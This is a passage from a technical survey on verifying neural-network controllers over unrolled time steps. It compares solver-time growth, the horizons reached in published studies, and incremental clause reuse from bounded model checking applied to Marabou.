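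The other kind of repetition happens inside each query. At depth 3, Reluplex must search again through the phases of steps 1 and 2 in combination with those of step 3, whereas the exact method starts its third step from the finished polygons of the second. Reluplex also had a disadvantage unrelated to depth. The region outside a safe rectangle is not convex, so Reluplex needed several queries to answer each question, while the exact method handles such regions directly.

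In the pendulum run, the exact method reached step 51 after about 30 minutes. If the first step took at least a millisecond, the method's solver time grew by an average factor of at most roughly 1.33 per step.

These results come from favourable conditions. Each of the three systems has a state of only two numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, plus a constant. In two dimensions the reachable sets are polygons, which take little computation to cut and move.

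In higher dimensions, exact sets can also become too complex to compute in a reasonable time. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied a recurrent network with seven memory neurons that takes 110 steps to judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. They divided 30 ranges of input signals into three groups by difficulty and allowed 100 minutes for each range. In one group of three ranges, the polytopes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons) had about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps, and the method ran out of time on all three ranges.

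NNV, a tool that describes the same sets in a different form, averaged half a second on those three. But in another group of eight ranges, where the main problem was the number of polytopes, NNV's exact mode solved none, while the method of Zhang and colleagues solved four. The growth rate of exact sets thus depends on both the network and how the tool stores the sets.

### A recurrent pendulum controller, step by step

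Sotoudeh and Thakur report only the last depth reached. The best sources for solver times at every depth are two studies from a single research group. In the first, Akintunde and colleagues tested the recurrent pendulum controller whose variable counts appeared in the previous section. The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the property is that after n steps it leans no further than an angle ε to the left.

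They report one violation in detail. For ε = π/70, the controller pushes left three times in a row and the pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046, just past the limit. The standard equations for this pendulum reproduce that end state. If the controller keeps pushing left, the equations predict that the pendulum will pass π/50 at step 4, π/30 at step 5 and π/10 at step 8. No trajectory from the start set can lean further left than this one, so for each limit, all queries before the predicted violation should be UNSAT. The table lists solving times in seconds for the more compact of the two encodings, with "SAT" wherever this calculation predicts a violation.

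| Steps | ε = π/10 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/50 | ε = π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 1.068 | 6.092 | 0.125 SAT |
| 4 | 2.176 | 5.359 | 0.182 SAT | 0.198 SAT |
| 5 | 10.04 | 0.293 SAT | 0.317 SAT | 0.294 SAT |
| 6 | 13.99 | 0.367 SAT | 0.357 SAT | 0.359 SAT |
| 7 | 31.93 | 0.497 SAT | 0.488 SAT | 0.478 SAT |
| 8 | 0.689 SAT | 0.660 SAT | 0.696 SAT | 0.703 SAT |

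In every column, solver time rises while the answer is UNSAT, then falls sharply at the step where the calculation predicts the first violation. At ε = π/10 it drops from 32 seconds to 0.7 seconds, even though the query is larger. Averaging SAT and UNSAT times at each depth would hide most of the growth.

The row for three steps shows that solver time depends on more than depth. Its first three queries are all UNSAT and the same size, but the π/50 query took 25 times as long as the π/10 query. The leftmost trajectory reaches −0.046 at this step. Even crude bounds can exclude a violation of the π/10 limit of −0.314, which is far away, but the π/50 limit of −0.063 is close.

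The choice of encoding can matter even more. At eight steps, the other encoding has a little over twice as many variables, and for ε = π/10 it took 693 seconds, compared with 0.7. The gap was much smaller at seven steps, the last UNSAT query for that ε, where the times were 54 and 32 seconds.

### A frozen lake and two aircraft

The later study by Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of handling a non-deterministic environment. The first puts all possible reactions into one large query and lets the MILP solver choose among them. The second creates a separate, smaller query for each path, or sequence of reactions.

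One test system is a frozen lake, a grid of nine tiles with two holes. A network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs chooses the agent's direction, but the ice is slippery, so the agent may slide to either side of it. The property to verify is that the agent avoids the holes for k steps.

The other system, VerticalCAS, is a set of nine networks that advise a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The pilot may respond to each piece of advice with up to three different accelerations. The property to verify is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in altitude after k seconds. In the table, the pilot's aircraft initially descends at 19.5 feet per second, the gentlest descent in the study. Both properties hold at every depth shown. Times are in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

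| k | Lake, one query | Lake, query per path | Aircraft, one query | Aircraft, query per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 9.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 915 | 3.37 | 0.19 | 4.76 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 0.22 | 14.7 |
| 9 | timeout | 32.5 | 0.27 | 47.5 |
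| 10 | timeout | 111 | 0.48 | 170 |

Separate queries were about 340 times faster than the single query on the lake at k = 8, but the single query was about 350 times faster on the aircraft at k = 10.

Akintunde and colleagues attribute this reversal to how tight the bounds are. The lake model represents the agent's position by nine numbers, with 1 for the occupied tile and 0 for the others. When the agent may slide from the centre to any of three tiles, the single query lets three of these numbers range between 0 and 1. The bounds then allow the agent to be on all three tiles at once or on none, and they get looser with every further step. A separate query follows one path, so the agent's tile is known exactly and the tool can dismiss the query almost at once. In the aircraft system, the bounds stay tight even when one query covers all the reactions, so the solver has little to search.

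Using a separate query for each path is exact but requires many queries. With three possible reactions per step, there are up to 3^k paths at depth k, or 59,049 at k = 10. From k = 5 on, solver time roughly triples with each added step in both systems.

The exponential growth in the lake problem comes from treating every path as new, even when it leads back to a tile that earlier paths have visited. The problem itself doesn't require this growth. The agent can only be on one of nine tiles, so nine evaluations of the network are enough to work out where it can go from each tile. A person could then settle the question for any k by hand.

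### Whether the growth is exponential

The next table summarises the UNSAT runs. The average growth factor is the constant g by which the first solver time in the range is repeatedly multiplied to reach the last.

| System and method | Depths | Average g | Smallest and largest ratio between neighbouring depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, one query | 2–8 | 6.1 | 3.2 and 25 |
| Lake, query per path | 5–10 | 3.1 | 2.8 and 3.4 |
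| Aircraft, one query | 2–10 | 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.8 |
| Aircraft, query per path | 5–10 | 3.1 | 2.8 and 3.6 |
| Recurrent pendulum, compact encoding, ε = π/10 | 2–7 | 3.5 | 1.4 and 8.8 |
| Recurrent pendulum, larger encoding, ε = π/10 | 2–7 | 4.0 | 0.7 and 8.0 |

Growth is clearly exponential in the two runs with a query per path, where the ratio stays near 3 because of the number of paths. The other runs are less regular, but their times can be compared with an exponential curve and a power law, in which time grows like k^a for some fixed a. For the single lake query, the exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the times and the power law for 85%. For the compact pendulum encoding, the exponential accounts for 95% and the power law, with a of about 4.8, for 98%. Each run has only seven or eight points, and some times are a few hundredths of a second or less, so these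 fits can't determine which kind of growth is correct. They do show that exponential growth is not a safe assumption for every system.

How far a faster solver extends the horizon depends on whether solver time grows with depth as a power law or exponentially. Under a power law with exponent a, a speed-up of s multiplies the horizon by s^(1/a). For the pendulum, a 1.92-fold speed-up would then raise a horizon of seven steps to about eight. The exponential formula with g = 3.5 predicts a gain of only half a step.

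Even a growth rate that fits the measured solver times well may fail at the next depth. In the aircraft system, Akintunde and colleagues tried steeper initial descents, some of which bring the aircraft close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. At 39 feet per second, the single query took 0.04 seconds at k = 1 and 0.51 seconds at k = 8, growing by an average factor of 1.4 per step. It then took 228 seconds at k = 9, about 450 times as long as at k = 8, and 68 seconds at k = 10.

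## Horizons reached in published studies

Most published proofs from unrolled queries cover ten steps or fewer. One experiment reached a depth of 500, but its steps were so short that they covered only ten seconds in total. A step count is hard to interpret without the step length, the start set and the property being verified.

### A cart and a pole

In an early attempt, much of the difficulty came from the environment model. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) studied a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole on top of the cart. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every 20 milliseconds, a small network sets the force on the cart. Its neurons use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, so there are no ReLU phases to try. The solver, iSAT3, keeps an interval of possible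 values for every variable and narrows these intervals with interval arithmetic. When it can't narrow them further, it splits one.

The model divides each 20-millisecond physics step into ten parts and evaluates the equations of motion four times in each. iSAT3 has no loops, so Scheibler and colleagues had to write out all 40 evaluations, which produced more than 400 constraints. The solver performed poorly on these long chains. It ignores very small improvements to a bound, and often recomputed the same intervals because it processed the constraints in an unfavourable order.

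They then built the network and the physics into the solver as functions that it could evaluate directly. This left only five variables per step for the solver to handle: the four state variables and the force. For the simpler of two properties, the number of internal solver variables at depth 3 fell from 187,804 to 361. The table gives solving times in seconds. Each query was limited to 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

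| Depth | Simple property, written out | Simple property, built in | Complex property, written out | Complex property, built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.34 | 6.06 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 95.1 | 0.36 | 78.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 660 | 0.40 | timeout | 0.98 |
| 5 | timeout | 0.47 | timeout | 3.80 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.70 | timeout | 1.74 |
| 100 | out of memory | 5.94 | – | – |
| 500 | out of memory | 75.3 | – | – |

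The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range, so the solver mostly computes forwards. At depth 500 this probably means pushing intervals through the loop 500 times with little search. Even so, the solver needed 1,024 bits of precision, because it rounds every interval outwards to stay sound and the rounding accumulates. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, so the solver must also reason backwards from outputs to inputs. Its largest depth is ten steps, which covers a fifth of a second.

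Scheibler and colleagues don't report the start set, the size of the network or whether the answers were SAT or UNSAT, so the depth of 500 may not be a provable horizon. They concluded that their method could handle only small depths and very basic safety properties. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) says the network had 26 nodes and cites the experiment as a sign that even a network this small was challenging to verify.

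### Violations at small depths

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues introduced Verily, a tool that builds unrolled queries and passes them to Marabou. They define k as the number of states, so k = 2 means two copies of the network with one transition between them. On a laptop, they tested Pensieve, which streams video; DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster; and Custard, which controls how fast a computer sends data.

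DeepRM failed three of its four properties at k = 2, and the queries took a few seconds on average. For example, when the cluster was fully occupied and five jobs were waiting, the network could try to start a job instead of waiting for resources. These are errors in a single decision, and a later study found them at k = 1.

Pensieve violated both of its properties at k = 2. Its inputs include past download times and past throughputs, whose product must equal the size of the downloaded chunk. Marabou couldn't express a product of two variables, so Kazak and colleagues fixed the download times and ran 160 queries for each property, at about 40 seconds per query. This is a reasonable way to search for violations, but even if all 160 queries had been UNSAT, every other combination of download times would have remained unchecked.

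For Custard, Kazak and colleagues checked whether the controller could get stuck at a low sending rate because a state leads straight back to itself. The query returned UNSAT after about a minute. This rules out a single state that repeats itself, but not a cycle through two or more low rates. They left larger values of k to future work.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) unrolled to greater depths in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, using a successor tool, whiRL 1.0, which also uses Marabou and counts depth in states. They ran it on a single processor thread. Marabou didn't support Aurora's original activation function, so they retrained Aurora with ReLUs, and their results are for this variant. The table shows the four properties they tested.

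| Network conditions | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | rate eventually changes | no violation up to k = 10 | seconds |
| excellent | rate eventually rises | violation at k = 2 | seconds |
| high packet loss | rate falls at once | violation at k = 1 | seconds |
| high packet loss | rate eventually falls | no violation up to k = 8, timeouts at 9 and 10 | seconds up to k = 3, minutes for 4–6, hours for 7–8 |

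The first and last rows report queries about the same network, run on the same machine. At depth 10, the first query took seconds and the last exceeded 24 hours. A likely reason is that the last property allows a wider range of inputs, which usually leaves more ReLUs unstable. The first property fixes the ratio of packets sent to packets received at exactly 1, whereas the last allows any ratio of 2 or more.

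The times for the last property are too coarse to give a precise growth factor. From k = 3 to k = 8, the average factor is between 2.3 and 10.

For the "eventually" properties, whiRL 1.0 searched for cycles, which are sequences of bad states that return to an earlier state and could therefore repeat forever. This makes the query easier because a cycle of k states contains at most k different observations. At k = 5, it has 15 free values, compared with 42 for an arbitrary sequence. But an UNSAT answer at k = 8 rules out only short cycles. Eliyahu and colleagues note that a controller could also misbehave forever without returning to exactly the same state.

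The study checked Pensieve on complete short videos. For each k from 2 to 8, the video had k + 1 four-second chunks, with the first already downloaded. In excellent conditions, the tool found a violation at every depth, in which Pensieve streamed all the remaining chunks at the lowest resolution. In poor conditions, where Pensieve should not keep choosing higher resolutions, the tool found no violation at any of these depths. Solving took a few seconds at k = 2 and about an hour at k = 8, so the time grew by a factor of about 3 for each step. If that factor held, a proof for a two-minute video would take more than a million years.

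### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir and colleagues tested the same three controllers again on a six-core desktop computer, using whiRL 2.0, which adds k-induction. They proved within a few seconds, at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. The proof described earlier, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions, needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

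These two times concern different properties, so their ratio (about 15, if "a few seconds" means five) is not a growth factor. Both proofs cover runs of any length, so k = 5 is not a longer horizon than k = 2. For this kind of property, a smaller k gives a stronger result. UNSAT at k = 2 means that Aurora never goes two steps in a row without raising its rate, while UNSAT at k = 5 still allows four steps in a row without lowering it.

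whiRL 1.0 needed only minutes at k = 5 for the same poor-conditions property, on a single thread, but it considered only cycles. The later proof also settles the depths at which whiRL 1.0 timed out, provided that the network and the thresholds were the same. A cycle of nine or ten bad states could repeat forever and would therefore contain five bad states in a row, which the proof at k = 5 excludes.

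The proof for excellent conditions conflicts with the earlier study. Eliyahu and colleagues found a run at k = 2 in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum. That run would refute the proof if both studies used the same network and definition of excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues describe the property as unchanged, but they leave the permitted range of latency as a parameter, whereas the earlier study gives 0.01. The networks may also differ. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to a similar average reward, and the versions failed on different kinds of input. The property names may also have been mixed up, since Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties in their conference slides.

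The proof for Pensieve, at k = 1, took about 20 minutes. It shows that Pensieve never picks the highest resolution when the buffer holds only four seconds of video, recent downloads were slow, and the last chunk had the second-lowest resolution. The query contains one copy of the network, so the proof covers a single decision, whenever those conditions arise. It took far longer than the two-copy query in whiRL 1.0, even though it ran on a faster machine. The earlier query started from the beginning of a video, where nearly all of the download history is zero, while this one had to cover a full history of eight slow downloads.

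Single-decision proofs can also explain violations. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that if all the waiting jobs are identical, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. The violations at full occupancy were therefore typical of this network, and a deeper query would have added nothing.

### Training for a longer horizon

The controllers in the studies above were fixed before verification began. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train the controller so that a verifier can prove it safe for longer. Training starts with a short horizon and extends it in stages. If one controller can't be verified for the whole set of initial states, they train several and choose between them according to the initial state. On five control problems, the verified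 horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. This gain depends on the controller as well as the verifier, so it doesn't carry over to a network that has already been trained.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, also alternate between training and verification. Their verifier, Reinfier, translates a property and a depth k into queries for existing tools such as Marabou. If the property fails, Reinfier searches for the strictest version that holds. For example, the property might require the output to stay above 0 when it is only guaranteed to stay above −5. The gap between these bounds then affects the rewards in the next round of training.

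Finding that limit by binary search takes about ten queries if the search range is a thousand times as wide as the required precision. Any increase in solving time with depth therefore affects all ten or so queries.

Yang and colleagues tested six control tasks, with networks ranging from two layers of 20 neurons to layers of 300 and 400. Controllers trained with their method satisfied every property, while ordinarily trained controllers failed on three of the six tasks. However, three of the properties concern a single decision, such as not accelerating left when a car is moving right at high speed. The results table lists which properties held but not the unrolling depths or solving times, so it can't be used to compare horizons. Yang and colleagues name long verification times as a limitation.

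Zhang and Xu's 2026 analysis of two carts, described earlier, covers four steps with exact sets. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) verify Aurora and Pensieve with queries that contain two copies of the network. One copy receives an observation and the other a slightly altered version of it, and the query checks whether their actions differ too much. Although the query looks much like an unrolled one, the copies don't represent successive steps, so the result doesn't establish a horizon.

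### The results side by side

The table collects the main results, including those from the previous section. "Not stated" marks a detail that the paper leaves out, and a dash marks any other gap. For the networking controllers, the state size is the number of inputs to the network. Depths are given as each study reports them, so k counts states in the Verily and whiRL rows.

| System and study | Network | State size | Start set | Step length | Depth | Outcome | Time | Hardware |
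|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, simple property, written out (Scheibler and colleagues) | 26 nodes | 4 | not stated | 20 ms | 3 | solved, answer not stated | 660 s | 16 cores |
| Same, built in | 26 nodes | 4 | not stated | 20 ms | 500 | solved, answer not stated | 75 s | 16 cores |
| Cart and pole, complex property, built in | 26 nodes | 4 | not stated | 20 ms | 10 | solved, answer not stated | 1.7 s | 16 cores |
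| DeepRM (Kazak and colleagues) | 20 neurons | over 2,000 | states matching the property | one time unit | 2 | violation | seconds | laptop |
| Pensieve (Kazak and colleagues) | 384 neurons | 25 | 160 sampled download histories | 4 s of video | 2 | violation | 100 min per property | laptop |
| Custard (Kazak and colleagues) | not stated | not stated | any steady history | not stated | 2 | no state repeats itself | 1 min | laptop |
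| Aurora, rate changes (Eliyahu and colleagues) | 48 ReLUs | 30 | any history in excellent conditions | not stated | 10 | no cycle | seconds | 1 thread |
| Aurora, rate falls (Eliyahu and colleagues) | 48 ReLUs | 30 | any history with high loss | not stated | 8 | no cycle, timeout at 9 | hours | 1 thread |
| Pensieve, poor conditions (Eliyahu and colleagues) | 384 neurons | 25 | start of a video | 4 s of video | 8 | proof | about 1 h | 1 thread |
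| Aurora, rate rises (Amir and colleagues) | 48 ReLUs | 30 | any history in excellent conditions | not stated | 2 | proof for any length | seconds | 6 cores |
| Aurora, rate falls (Amir and colleagues) | 48 ReLUs | 30 | any history with high loss | not stated | 5 | proof for any length | 4.5 h | 6 cores |
| Pensieve, poor conditions (Amir and colleagues) | 384 neurons | 25 | any slow download history | 4 s of video | 1 | proof for any length | 20 min | 6 cores |
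| Pendulum, Reluplex (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | – | 2 | angle and velocity within ±0.35 | – | 2 | proof | 1 h limit | 16 cores |
| Quadcopter, Reluplex (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | – | 2 | – | – | 6 | proof | 1 h limit | 16 cores |
| Satellite, Reluplex (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | – | 2 | – | – | 4 | proof | 1 h limit | 16 cores |
| Recurrent pendulum, ε = π/10 (Akintunde and colleagues) | 16 hidden units | 2 | upright or leaning slightly right | – | 7 | proof | 32 s | – |
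| Frozen lake, one query (Akintunde and colleagues) | 64 ReLUs | 9 | – | one move | 8 | proof, timeout at 9 | 58 min | – |
| Two aircraft, one query (Akintunde and colleagues) | nine networks of 100 ReLUs | – | descent at 19.5 ft/s | 1 s | 10 | proof | 0.5 s | – |

### Which comparisons are fair

Depth 500 for the cart and pole and depth 10 for the two aircraft both cover ten seconds. The depths differ because a fast-moving pole needs short steps, while an aircraft's altitude changes slowly enough for one decision per second, so neither depth is better in itself. Comparing seconds is fairer than comparing steps when two studies use the same system with different step lengths.

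The start set can matter more than the depth. If it contains a single state and the loop is deterministic, one simulation of any length shows whether the property holds over those steps, apart from rounding errors. Proofs for a small region around a state fall between this case and a proof for the whole operating range. Zangooei and colleagues criticize earlier work on Pensieve because the user had to fix values such as the past throughput, so each proof covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

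A long horizon can also be easy to prove when the system is contracting. In the earlier example x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1), a start set of [1.1, 1.2] keeps the ReLU active in every copy, so a solver with tight bounds never has to split. A hundred-step proof would then show that the controller is well behaved, but it would not test how well the solver handles unstable ReLUs.

Different time limits also distort comparisons. Scheibler and colleagues allowed 15 minutes, Sotoudeh and Thakur one hour, and Eliyahu and colleagues 24 hours. With a growth factor of 3, raising the limit from 15 minutes to 24 hours adds about four steps to the horizon on the same problem and machine. Most proofs in the table cover ten steps or fewer, so a difference of four steps between two papers may be due entirely to their time limits.

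Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Scheibler and colleagues changed only the encoding when they went from 3 steps to 500, so the encoding explains the gain, at least for the simple property. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise gave Reluplex and their exact method the same controllers and limits. Across papers, solving times are comparable only if the network, start set, environment model and property are identical and the hardware is similar. The two whiRL studies both used Aurora and Pensieve, but with different queries, so their solving times aren't comparable.

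Violations are easier to compare, because their validity doesn't depend on the solver or the time limit. If the solver has ruled out all shorter violations, the depth of the one it found is a property of the system. But that depth doesn't belong in a ranking of provable horizons.

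## Incremental solving: keeping what was learned at smaller depths

A verifier that restarts at depth k + 1 repeats its work on the first k steps. Reinfier, the verifier by Yang and colleagues, does this: it raises k from 1, unrolls the network again at each depth and sends the result to a solver (*Reinfier and Reintrainer*, 2024). The tool by Amir and colleagues alternates between queries that unroll from the start set and k-induction queries until one series settles the property or time runs out.

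Skipping the smaller queries would save little, because the largest one often takes most of the time. To extend the horizon, a solver has to reuse what it learned at smaller depths to shorten the search at the next depth. Solvers for hardware verification have done this for more than twenty years.

### Clause reuse in hardware verification

Hardware engineers unroll digital circuits in the same way and call it bounded model checking. Every variable in a circuit is either true or false, so a SAT solver can handle the query without arithmetic. When its assignments lead to a contradiction, the solver finds the ones responsible and records a conflict clause that rules out that combination.

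All copies of a circuit have the same structure, so a clause about some steps often holds for others too. Shtrichman (2000), in *Tuning SAT Checkers for Bounded Model Checking*, used this to add copies of clauses shifted to other steps. For example, if setting x true at step 4, z false at step 5 and y false at step 7 leads to a contradiction, the same values at steps 3, 4 and 6 should too. However, the start state breaks this symmetry, and it can affect every later step. Shtrichman therefore proposed testing each shifted clause by assigning the values it excludes and checking whether simple inference finds a contradiction. The shifted clauses sped up the search in every test case, though not dramatically.

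Keeping clauses from one depth to the next raises another problem, because the solver has to withdraw the condition that the state at step k is bad. Eén and Sörensson solved it in a 2003 paper that forms a chapter of Sörensson's thesis, *Effective SAT Solving* (2008). They changed five lines of code so that their solver accepts assumptions that hold for one call only. Each bad-state condition gets a switch variable, and the call at depth 3 assumes that switch 3 is on. Any clause that depends on the condition includes the switch, as in "switch 3 is off, or y is true". At depth 4 the solver turns switch 3 off, so this clause has no effect, while clauses without the switch still apply.

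On a property that needed 97 steps, checking every depth took 10.7 seconds with one continuously running solver and 141.8 seconds with a solver restarted at each depth. Sörensson's table includes nine properties that both methods could solve and that took the incremental solver at least five seconds. On these, reusing what the solver had learned made the search for violations between 1.9 and 13 times faster.

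Part of this gain arises because solver time grows slowly with depth on the circuit queries. If it grows by 5% per step, all the queries up to some depth can take 21 times as long as the last one alone, so restarting is very wasteful. If it triples at each step, which is more typical of the neural network experiments, they take at most 1.5 times as long.

Reuse can also shorten the last query. Wieringa's *On Incremental Satisfiability and Bounded Model Checking* describes a circuit for which a fresh solver needed about 100 seconds to prove that depth 150 was safe. An incremental solver proved every depth from 0 to 150 in half that time, apparently because it could extend the same short argument at each step. On another circuit, the solver returned to variables from early steps each time a step was added, and had to search much of the space again. In cases like this, solving every depth incrementally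 took longer than solving the largest one from scratch.

Incremental solving is now standard for circuits, according to *FRAIG-BMC* (2025). *Incremental Proofs for Bounded Model Checking* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) extends it to produce proofs that cover a whole series of queries.

### Which facts carry over

The same reasoning applies to a neural network in a loop. Let P(k) be the part of the unrolled query that describes the start set and the first k transitions. If the verifier has already excluded violations at smaller depths, it only has to check whether the last state is in B, so the query at depth k is P(k) ∧ x(k) ∈ B.

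P(k+1) is P(k) with one more transition, so P(k+1) implies P(k). If P(k) alone rules out some combination of phases in the first k copies, then P(k+1) rules it out too. The conflict clause that excludes this combination therefore remains valid at every greater depth.

This argument fails for a clause whose derivation used x(k) ∈ B. The query at depth k + 1 replaces that condition with x(k+1) ∈ B, so trajectories that the old condition excluded become possible again.

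The solver can move a learned clause to later steps only if the clause follows from the transitions alone. Every copy of the transition has the same equations, so adding m to each step number in the derivation gives a valid derivation of the shifted clause. Yin, He and colleagues (2014) prove this as a lemma in *Clause Replication and Reuse in Incremental Temporal Induction*. A derivation that uses x(0) ∈ S can't be shifted this way, because x(m) may lie outside the start set.

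The one-ReLU system from earlier, x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1) with start set [0.4, 0.64], has facts of all three kinds. Let the bad states be those with x ≥ 2.

| Fact | Follows from | Valid at greater depth? | Valid when shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ReLU in copy 2 is inactive | start set and transitions | yes | no |
| The ReLU in copy 3 is active | transitions and x(3) ≥ 2 | no | only if the bad state shifts too |
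| If the ReLU in copy 3 is active, so is the one in copy 4 | transitions | yes | yes |

The fact in the top row doesn't shift because the ReLU in copy 4 is always active. The middle row holds because an inactive ReLU in copy 3 would mean x(2) ≤ 1 and therefore x(3) ≤ 1.5, which is not a bad state. At depth 4, the middle row's clause would wrongly exclude the real trajectory that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.9 at step 2. The bottom row holds because any state above 1 leads to a next state above 1.5.

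Shifting that last clause can save a lot of work. Copying it to every pair of neighbouring steps means the ReLUs can change from inactive to active only once. At depth 20, this leaves only 19 of the 262,144 phase patterns that interval arithmetic allows.

A solver must track what each learned clause depends on to determine which clauses it may shift. Yin and colleagues give the start set, every transition and every property condition its own switch, and each learned clause includes the switches for everything it depends on. If a clause that depends on the start set is shifted three steps later, it refers to a switch for "x(3) is in the start set". Nothing turns that switch on, so the shifted clause is harmless. The scheme can also reuse clauses like the one in the middle row, because the bad-state switch shifts with the rest.

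Tracking dependencies is harder for neural networks, because most contradictions rest on numeric bounds that the solver computed from the start set. To rule out an active ReLU in copy 3 followed by an inactive one in copy 4, a solver might use the bound x(2) ≤ 1.44, even though the contradiction doesn't need it. It would then have to treat the resulting clause as dependent on the start set and could not shift it. A clause about phases also can't express a fact such as x(3) ≤ 1.72, so keeping numeric bounds requires a separate technique.

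### Conflict clauses in Marabou

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, added clause reuse to Marabou for series of queries about one network. The method works as follows:

1. Whenever Marabou's bounds rule out a violation at a node of the search tree, Marabou records all the phases chosen on the way to that node as a conflict clause.
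2. Each new query comes with a list of earlier queries whose clauses it may inherit. Marabou loads these clauses into CaDiCaL, a SAT solver.
3. At every node, Marabou first computes bounds as usual and then passes the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL. If they contradict the clauses, Marabou closes the node. If the clauses force further phases, Marabou adds those as constraints.

A query can inherit clauses from an earlier query if it refines the earlier one. A query refines another if both concern the same network and the new input set and set of undesired outputs are subsets of the old ones. The inherited clauses remain valid because any input that satisfied the new query with an excluded combination of phases would also satisfy the old query with the same phases, and solving the old query already ruled that out.

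One test measured robustness radii, meaning how far an image of a handwritten digit can change before the network might classify it differently. A binary search tried different radii, and each query reused clauses only from queries with a larger radius. Reusing clauses reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Within the time limit, Marabou determined the radius for 185 of 1,000 images with reuse and 160 without it.

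Another test used input splitting, in which Marabou halves the widest input range when a query exceeds its time limit, then tries each half, reusing the clauses learned in the failed attempt. The queries came from training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The certificate is a second network whose output must decrease as the spacecraft approaches its goal. Of 680 queries, 189 needed no splitting. On the other 491, reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. The reused clauses closed a node or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average, so a few well-placed clauses may be enough to produce the speed-up.

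The third test looked for small sets of pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that later queries could use. For those 70 images, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, and recording clauses sometimes slowed the search slightly in the first 20 seconds.

None of the three tests increases the unrolling depth. If the same speed-ups held for unrolled queries, they would extend the horizon by 0.27 and 0.59 steps with a growth factor of 3, or by 1.6 and 3.6 steps with a growth factor of 1.2. Reuse could extend the horizon further if its speed-up grew with depth, which would lower the growth factor, but tests at a fixed depth can't show whether this happens.

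### Encodings that satisfy the refinement condition

A query with k + 1 copies concerns a different network from a query with k copies, so it fails the condition as written. One way around this is to fix a maximum depth K in advance. Every query then uses the same chain of K copies, which outputs all K states, and only the set of undesired outputs changes between queries.

| Question about the K-step chain | Undesired outputs as j grows | Direction in which clauses can pass |
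|---|---|---|
| Is there a violation at any step up to j? | set grows | from larger j to smaller j |
| Is there a violation at exactly step j? | sets don't contain each other | none |
| Do all steps from 1 to j go wrong? | set shrinks | from smaller j to larger j |

When each query checks for a violation at any step up to j, learned clauses carry over from larger j to smaller j, so a verifier that works up from small depths can't reuse them. To reuse clauses, it has to start with the hardest query, which covers any step up to K. An UNSAT answer completes the proof and a SAT answer shows that the system is unsafe, so reuse helps only if this query times out. The verifier can then check each step separately, using the clauses from the failed attempt in every query. This resembles the input-splitting test, except that the verifier divides the problem by time step. But every query, even one about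 step 1, contains all K copies.

Sörensson's results for circuits suggest that starting with the largest query does not reliably save time. On nine properties with a known violation, he compared incremental search with a single query covering all steps up to a depth 25% beyond the violation. The single query was slower in five cases and faster in four. All nine single queries were satisfiable, so the results provide little evidence about proofs.

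A verifier that wants to work upwards could use switches instead. The base query would contain the K copies without any bad-state condition, and turning on switch j would add the condition for step j. Each query about an exact step would then be a refinement of the base query. However, Marabou's clauses include every choice on the path to a closed node, even those the contradiction didn't need. If the switch counts as one of these choices, every clause learned at step j contains switch j and has no effect on the next query. Elsaleh and colleagues leave removing unnecessary choices to future work. In their tests, the extra choices only make the clauses weaker, but here they would prevent reuse altogether.

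A solver could avoid this by checking whether a closed node still contains a contradiction without the bad-state condition. If it does, the solver can drop the switch from the clause. This requires an extra calculation per node, and many nodes may fail the check. In the one-ReLU example at depth 3, the solver closes both cases because the bad-state condition requires x(3) ≥ 2, but x(3) is at most 1.72 in the active case and 1.5 in the inactive case. Both cases are possible without that condition, so neither conflict can be reused at depth 4.

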